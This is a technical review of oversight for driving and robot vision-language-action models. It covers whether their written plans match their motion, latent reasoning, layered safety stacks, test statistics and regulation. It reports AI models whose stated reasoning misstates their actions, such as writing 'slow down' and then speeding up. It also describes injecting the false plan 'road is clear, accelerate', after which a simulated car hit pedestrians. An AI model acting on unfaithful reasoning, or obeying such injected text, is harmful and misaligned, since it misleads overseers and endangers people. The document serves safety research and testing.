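Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the links. On 100 examples that four people had also labelled, it agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio, a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, judges single links with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Its scores then served as a reward for training a driving model, alongside a reward for staying close to the human driver's path.

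The table shows how often each link held in about 20,000 German driving scenes. The training data came from the United States.

| Link | Rewarded for path accuracy only | Rewarded by Pinocchio as well |
|---|---|---|
| Images and description | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 71.1% |
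| All five | 43.4% | 61.4% |

These numbers support the team's argument. For the model in the middle column, a check that compared only the decision with the path would approve 73.6% of cases, but at least one other link is broken in about two-fifths of those. The weakest link is between the images and the description, which a text-only reviewer can't check.

The benefit of Pinocchio itself is less clear. A simpler method, which rewarded the model for reasoning like an expert, reached 57.5% on all five links. Gemini supplied Pinocchio's training labels and also scored the final models, so the trained model may partly have learned to suit Gemini's judgement. Training for consistency also made the paths about 4% less accurate than those of the model trained on accuracy alone.

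Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards into 66 of the German scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles driving the wrong way. They counted how often a model recognised the hazard and changed its path in response. Their model did so in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%). The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes. More importantly, every model failed in over 90% of the scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down, then sped up.

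Even a perfect score on all five links doesn't prove that the text caused the motion. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a network could compute the path directly from the images and produce consistent text alongside it. Ruling this out requires changing the text and checking whether the path changes too.

### Rewriting the plan to see whether the motion changes

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' text with their motion. ORION, a driving model that answers questions about the scene before it outputs a path, had the best overall result. Its text and motion agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation.

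The team then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it when the road was empty. The distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell by an average of 44 cm. It fell by 43 cm when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 85 cm when they replaced the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated. The effect of the text on ORION's planned motion therefore didn't depend on what the text meant.

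Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its text and motion often disagreed, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. But inserting text that described a car blocking the road, when the road was empty, made Alpamayo cover 20 metres less in about six seconds.

Because Alpamayo's text influences its driving, the text is a more faithful account of that driving, but errors in it are also more dangerous. In simulation, the car stopped every time until researchers inserted the false text "road is clear, accelerate". It then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it still always stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. The simulator's images differ from Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely on the text more than it would on a real road.

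Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, add a useful control. Any edit might disturb a network a little, so they subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of meaning = (change in path after altering the meaning) − (change in path after a paraphrase).

For Alpamayo 1.5, this effect was 14% to 19% as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. For ORION and another driving model, AutoVLA, it averaged about 3%, compared with about 16% for deleting the text or replacing it with filler.

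They also compared the direction named in the text with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes, even though the meaning of its text had little influence on the path. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155, about what chance would produce. This measure may be too harsh, because a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a mismatch. Still, a reader of Alpamayo's text would learn something about whether the car would brake, but almost nothing about which way it would steer.

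*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepThinkVLA's text with the movements of the robot arm's gripper. When the text included a planned grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly during the next chunk of actions in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and didn't noticeably move in 76.1%. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, since the arm can still be on its way to the object, but the opposite movements are less likely to be.

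The team then trained a separate network to estimate, while a model is still writing, whether the finished text will be correct. If the estimate is too low, the system favours words that raise it. With this method, both models wrote correct text more often, but only one of them behaved better.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Correct texts | 75.9% | 90.0% |
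| Alpamayo 1.5 | Collisions in 300 difficult scenes | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Correct claims about what it is holding | 69.3% | 90.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Task success | 78.9% | 78.3% |

With the correction, Alpamayo's collision rate across all 888 driving scenes fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance. The correction also made the model 81% slower.

In a separate test of 100 runs, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86% with its own text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences is statistically significant, and they don't suggest that the robot needs its plan.

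The robot's written plan can matter more when nothing else identifies the goal. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong objects, and its success rate was 11.5%. The rate rose to 59.3% when they inserted the plan it would have written for the correct instruction. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was already correct, so the plan added little information. A person may therefore be able to redirect this robot to a different object by editing its plan, but the edit won't reliably control when the gripper opens.

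Some simpler tests are easy to misread. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), giving a small VLA a contradictory plan cut its success rate by 45 percentage points over 40 runs. An empty plan cut it by 40 points, so the first result is not strong evidence that the robot follows its plan. *Fast ECoT* (2025) stops the text at different points and measures how far the action changes, treating a larger change as a sign of faithful reasoning. ORION's response to "depicts" shows that a large change can be unrelated to the text's meaning.

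A builder can test whether the stated plan affects the robot's movements by running the policy in the same scene with its own plan, a paraphrase, a version with the decision reversed, and nonsense of the same length. Only the reversed plan should reverse the motion. If nonsense changes the motion as much as the reversed plan does, reading the plan shouldn't count as a layer of oversight.

### Reasoning that leaves no text to read

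Some developers are removing the text altogether, partly because writing it takes time. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) also argues that words are a poor fit for motor control. A phrase like "pick up the plate" covers many action chunks but gives little guidance on the next one. The paper's model instead produces continuous thoughts, which are lists of numbers that it passes directly to the action network without turning them into words.

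Moving the reasoning into internal states reportedly raised average subtask success over π0.5 by 40.4% on one real robot and 26.3% on another. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) also does this, mainly to reduce delay. Given gains like these, other developers will probably do the same.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota call their model's thoughts "verifiable" in the sense that a second copy of the model can use them to predict the right actions. This tests whether the thoughts are useful, but it gives a person nothing to read. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies language models that also reason without a readable trace, and treats this as a safety concern.

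Researchers have proposed ways to turn such thoughts back into text, though the two methods below were developed for language and vision-language models, not robots. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) trains a separate decoder that translates the internal states into words while the model keeps reasoning. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains one model to reach the right answer through its internal thoughts and to write those thoughts out as readable steps.

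Decoded text warrants even more suspicion than an ordinary written plan. In the design with a separate decoder, the text never goes back into the planner, so it can't cause the answer. A decoder that has learned from sensible explanations may also produce one when the internal thought isn't sensible. The builder can still use a modified editing test, changing the internal thought and checking whether the decoded text and the motion change together.

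A system like SEAL could compare a predicted outcome with the person's instruction rather than with a written plan. That would work for "put the phone on the charging mat", but an instruction like "clear the counter" doesn't specify where the phone should go.

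## Testing the whole stack and judging whether it is enough

Layers that pass their own tests can still fail together. Suppose the kitchen robot's barrier filter makes the arm stall in front of a glass. The failure monitor raises an alarm, the fallback moves the arm away and calls the policy again, and the arm returns to the same spot and stalls again. Each layer has worked as designed, but the plates are still on the counter. A builder can find such loops only by running all the layers together, with the version of the policy that customers will get.

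### What to run and what to report

For each run, the builder should record whether the robot caused harm, whether it finished the task, and how many times it asked for help. The first two together also give the safe-success rate. Requests for help matter because someone has to answer them.

The builder then repeats the same starting scenes with one layer switched off at a time.

| Change | What the comparison measures |
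|---|---|
| Filter off | Contacts the filter prevents, and stalls it causes |
| Alarms ignored | Harm and wasted time that the monitor prevents |
| Fallback replaced by a plain stop | Whether the more elaborate responses are worth having |
| Language check off | Dangerous steps that would otherwise reach the arm |
| Everything off | How dangerous the policy is by itself |

Builders should test with a layer turned off only in simulation or among props, well away from people. If they add two things at once, such as written safety rules and a gate that enforces them, they need a separate comparison for each.

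The test needs to include moving hazards and tasks that none of the learned parts trained on, because any stack looks good in easy scenes. A filter that knew only an obstacle's starting position was almost useless once the obstacle moved, and some monitors got much worse on new tasks. The monitor's alarm threshold also has to be set using runs with the filter on, because the filter changes how the arm moves even when nothing goes wrong.

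Some tests should break the stack on purpose. The builder can cover a camera, delay the images by half a second, disconnect the language model, or have 50 simulated robots request help in the same minute. In each case, the builder should record the time from the start of the danger until the robot is in a safe state, including every delay.

### How much a clean test proves

If a robot causes harm in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, a test rules out any rate that would have produced a result this good less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is

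*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3/*n*.

So even after 300 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. The last column applies this to the robot from the earlier example, which does 400 runs a day.

| Runs without harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 3 a week |
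| 30,000 | 0.010% | 15 a year |

Showing that this robot causes harm at most once a year would take about 437,000 clean runs, or three years of work.

If a harmful run occurs, the team can't simply restart the count. A robot that causes harm in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without harm, so a team that repeats the 300-run test ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result. A reviewer should ask for the results of every test, including abandoned ones.

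When some runs do cause harm, the uncertainty goes in both directions. Agarwal and Raghunathan's real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter on, or 19%. The usual 95% interval runs from the rate at which three or more contacts would have only a 2.5% chance to the rate at which three or fewer would. The upper end solves

Σ<sub>k=0…3</sub> C(16, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>16−*k*</sup> = 0.025,

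where C(16, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 16. This gives 45.6%, and the matching equation for the lower end gives 4.0%.

Without the filter, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs, which gives an interval of 41% to 89%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but if the filter had no effect, a difference this large would turn up in only about 1% of such tests.

All of this assumes that runs are independent, but many tests repeat a few tasks many times. If harm depends mostly on the task, 300 runs of ten tasks are closer to ten observations than to 300. Finding no harm in ten tasks is compatible with harm in as many as 26% of tasks.

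Staging hazards makes better use of a limited number of runs. If a phone ends up near water in one job out of 1,000, 300 ordinary jobs will probably not include that hazard. The builder can instead set up 300 different scenes with a phone and a full sink. If the stack handles all of them, it probably misses at most 1% of such scenes, or at most one ruined phone per 100,000 jobs. This estimate holds only if the staged scenes are like the real ones and the builder knows how often the real ones occur.

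It also matters whether errors are measured as a percentage or as a daily count. The robot that Rachman and colleagues describe makes 100 mistakes a day even at 99% accuracy. If one mistake in 100 is dangerous and the oversight stack stops 90% of the dangerous ones, that robot causes harm about every ten days.

Proposed certification thresholds can be too weak to support the intervention rates they specify. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) describe a certification scheme that their company, Wybe Labs, wants regulators and hospitals to consider. In one example, a robot in a care institution would need at least 400 supervised hours at that site, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it could work with less supervision. Eide and Holt say the numbers are proposals and have not been validated empirically.

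That limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. But even a robot that needed none in that time could have a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.25 would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. The scheme does better in limiting each permission to one robot, one type of task and one site, and in not counting evidence from an institution towards work in a private home. A statistical bound has the same restriction, since it holds only for conditions like those in the test.

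### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose a filter and a language check each miss 10% of dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. But two layers often fail for the same reason. If a share *c* of situations defeats both, and their other misses are independent, then two layers that each miss a share *m* will together miss

*c* + (*m* − *c*)² ÷ (1 − *c*).

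With *m* = 10% and *c* = 4%, each layer misses another 6% of situations on its own. These separate misses overlap in only about 0.4% of situations, so the total is 4.4%, more than four times the figure for independent layers.

| Situations that defeat both layers | Missed by the pair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 4% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 10% |

A third layer with the same weakness would only reduce the 4.4% to about 4.0%. Halving the shared weakness, without changing the layers' performance elsewhere, would reduce it to 2.4%. The builder should therefore work on making the layers different before adding more of them.

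Designers can easily give two safeguards the same weakness by accident. A clear glass may be invisible to the depth camera that feeds both the filter and the world model. If one vision-language model both identifies hazards for the filter and approves the robot's actions, neither check will catch a phone that the model mistakes for soap. A monitor that reads the policy's internal features may miss the same things the policy does. A force sensor in the wrist or a separate person detector is useful partly because it fails in different situations.

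The builder measures the overlap by recording every layer's verdict on the same dangerous situations, even when another layer has already intervened. In 1,000 situations, independent layers would both miss about 10, while the pair in this example would both miss about 44. With only 100 situations, the expected counts are about 1 and 4, which are too close to tell apart reliably.

The overlap also affects how to interpret tests with one layer switched off. In those 1,000 situations, the two layers together let through 44, and either layer alone lets through 100. Switching one off adds only 56 failures, although that layer catches 900 by itself. A small increase may just mean that the other layer catches most of what that layer catches.

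Some layers also work only in sequence. If a monitor detects 90% of failures, 60% of those alarms come early enough, and the fallback works 95% of the time, together they prevent about 51% of failures (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95).

### Testing in a generated video world

Staging thousands of accidents with real robots is slow and can be dangerous. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, instead tested policies inside generated video. They fine-tuned Google's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's next planned poses, and generates the images that would follow. The policy then uses these images in place of real camera images to plan its next motion.

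The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 evaluations on a real two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. In familiar conditions, the policies ranked in the right order in the generated videos, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

They then used an image editor to change the first frame of each scene, and rebuilt the changed scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would affect success most, followed by a new background and then toys lying around. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only a few conditions.

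The ranking score was 0.06, where 0 is perfect. The score is the average, across conditions, of the largest real difference in success between two policies ranked in the wrong order. The worst ranking mistake in each condition therefore involved an average difference of 6 percentage points. With new objects, every policy did so badly that it was hard to rank them.

For safety tests, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, using a language model to reject any that didn't qualify. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it closed the lid on the scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way.

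This is a very good way to find problems but much weaker evidence that there are none, because the team rebuilt scenes in which the video had shown harm. Rebuilding those scenes checks for false alarms but not for accidents the video missed. The low predicted success rates don't mean that the simulator overestimates harm either. If it wrongly shows an arm failing to reach a knife, it also misses any injury the arm could have caused with that knife.

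The video simulator has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one example an object appeared from nowhere. Episodes last eight seconds, and people have to score them. Choromanski and colleagues tested policies without an oversight stack. A barrier filter that needs depth readings would have to estimate them from generated video, so a failure could come from the filter or the video. A builder can use the simulator to search for dangerous scenes, then measure the rates on hardware with soft props and dummies.

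### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will become Europe's main law for robots on 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. It excludes road vehicles, as well as household appliances for domestic use that fall under separate rules for electrical or radio equipment. The maker of a home kitchen robot therefore first has to establish which law applies. The regulation more clearly covers the same robot in a factory canteen.

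The regulation defines a safety function as one that reduces a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. How a manufacturer proves that such a function is good enough depends on how the function works.

| Safety function | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Device that detects people, or safety logic unit, without self-evolving machine learning | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body. |
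| Machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" | Always a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". In the everyday sense, a latent safety filter with frozen weights doesn't evolve. Intertek (2025), a company that certifies products, argues that a model trained before deployment still counts as self-evolving if it was designed to adapt its behaviour through that training. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading, but the regulation's wording allows one.

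The European Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors published four chapters in October 2026 but had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Builders who plan to sell a learned filter in 2027 should consult a notified body early.

Several of the regulation's requirements bear directly on an oversight stack:

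- A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Nothing may stop the machine from stopping once someone has given the command.
- Protective devices must stay fully effective or order a stop. A filter that passes on the policy's raw command when it finds no safe one would have trouble with this.
- The machine must not drop or throw what it is holding.
- A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard.
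- The design should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against plans that rely on a person watching a screen all day.

Machines designed for self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety decisions, which manufacturers keep for a year. Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators "what it is going to do and why". A written plan that has no influence on the arm would formally meet that requirement without telling operators what the arm will do.

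Few of today's general-purpose robots could be guaranteed never to drop anything. The regulation allows for this by requiring a machine to come as close as possible to an objective that the state of the art makes unreachable.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation, also by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full.

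Technical standards are further behind. The current versions of the industrial robot standards, ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, date from 2025. Eide and Holt describe them as covering physical matters such as collision forces, emergency stops and movement limits, but not whether a robot can recognise that it should decline a task.

They also don't cover the risks of a robot that walks, so the standards body ISO is preparing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a home kitchen. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the standard had no publication date and that the revised standard for service robots,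 ISO 13482, was still awaiting final approval.

China is moving quickly, though most of its documents are still plans. In August 2026, the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including test methods, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 30 November, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot research and development. They call for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026).

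Two days later, the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (李, 2026) gives the most detail on the ethical design standard, which would cover privacy, emotional dependence and a tamper-proof identity code for each robot. The planned standards on mechanical and electrical safety will probably matter more to someone overseeing motor commands.

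### Why a plain stop carries the formal claim

A conventional safety-rated stop is simple. A laser scanner or light curtain detects when something enters a zone around the robot. Two separate circuits carry the signal and check each other, and if they disagree or one fails, the robot brakes. Engineers know how each part can break and how often, so they can calculate how often the whole stop will fail, and that calculation stays the same when someone updates the VLA.

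A typical target for such a stop on an industrial robot is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of 3/*n*, showing this through testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot. Engineers can instead calculate the failure rate of a conventional stop from data on its parts, but they can't do this for a learned filter because its errors depend on the scene.

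There are good reasons to base part of the safety claim on learned layers. A scanner detects a person but not a phone held over a sink, so the plain stop does nothing about semantic hazards. It also halts the robot whenever someone comes close, which is tolerable in a fenced factory cell but makes a kitchen robot nearly useless. Cutting the power to a humanoid in mid-stride is itself a hazard. And if the safety claim doesn't rely on learned layers, nobody has to test them independently, even though they may prevent most of the harm.

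The argument against making a formal safety claim for a learned filter is that people may rely on it and drop other protections. For example, a factory operator who believes the filter is safety-rated may remove a fence. The evidence for the filter would hold only for scenes like those in the tests, and it would need renewing after every model update. IBF Solutions lists two technical reports on machine learning and machine safety, from 2021 and 2024, but such reports give guidance and don't set requirements to certify against.

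For hazards that can injure people, the case against relying on learned layers is stronger for now. A sensible compromise is to let them make the robot more cautious but never less. A learned filter may slow the arm or order a stop, but it can't cancel a stop or shrink the protected zone, so its mistakes may delay the work but won't weaken the rated stop. For semantic hazards, where there is no conventional alternative to a learned layer, the builder can publish a measured miss rate with its uncertainty interval and the test conditions. A buyer can check that result, although it provides less assurance than a certificate.

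The compromise doesn't solve the problem for home robots that must work within arm's reach of people. These robots need either hardware too light and slow to injure anyone, or a kind of evidence about learned layers that nobody has yet produced.

### A checklist for the reviewer

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which layer handles each hazard? | For some hazards, the only protection is the policy's training. |
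| What are the rates of harm, success and safe-success? | The builder gives only one of them, or gives percentages without the number of runs. |
| Did the tests use the full stack and the current policy? | The provider has updated the model since. |
| Did the tests include moving hazards, new tasks and people or dummies? | Every obstacle stood still. |
| How many different scenes were there? | Hundreds of runs repeat a handful of tasks. |
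| How often do two layers miss the same danger? | The builder multiplied their separate miss rates. |
| What happens when the filter finds no safe command? | The robot executes the original command. |
| How long does it take to reach a safe state? | The figure leaves out camera, network or human delays. |
| Can the robot wait safely if nobody answers? | It needs a reply within seconds, or it carries on without one. |
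| Does the safety-rated stop work with every learned part switched off? | The stop depends on the same computer or camera as the policy. |
| Who can suspend the robot after a near miss, and what do the logs record? | Nobody has the authority, or the logs record commands but not the layers' verdicts. |
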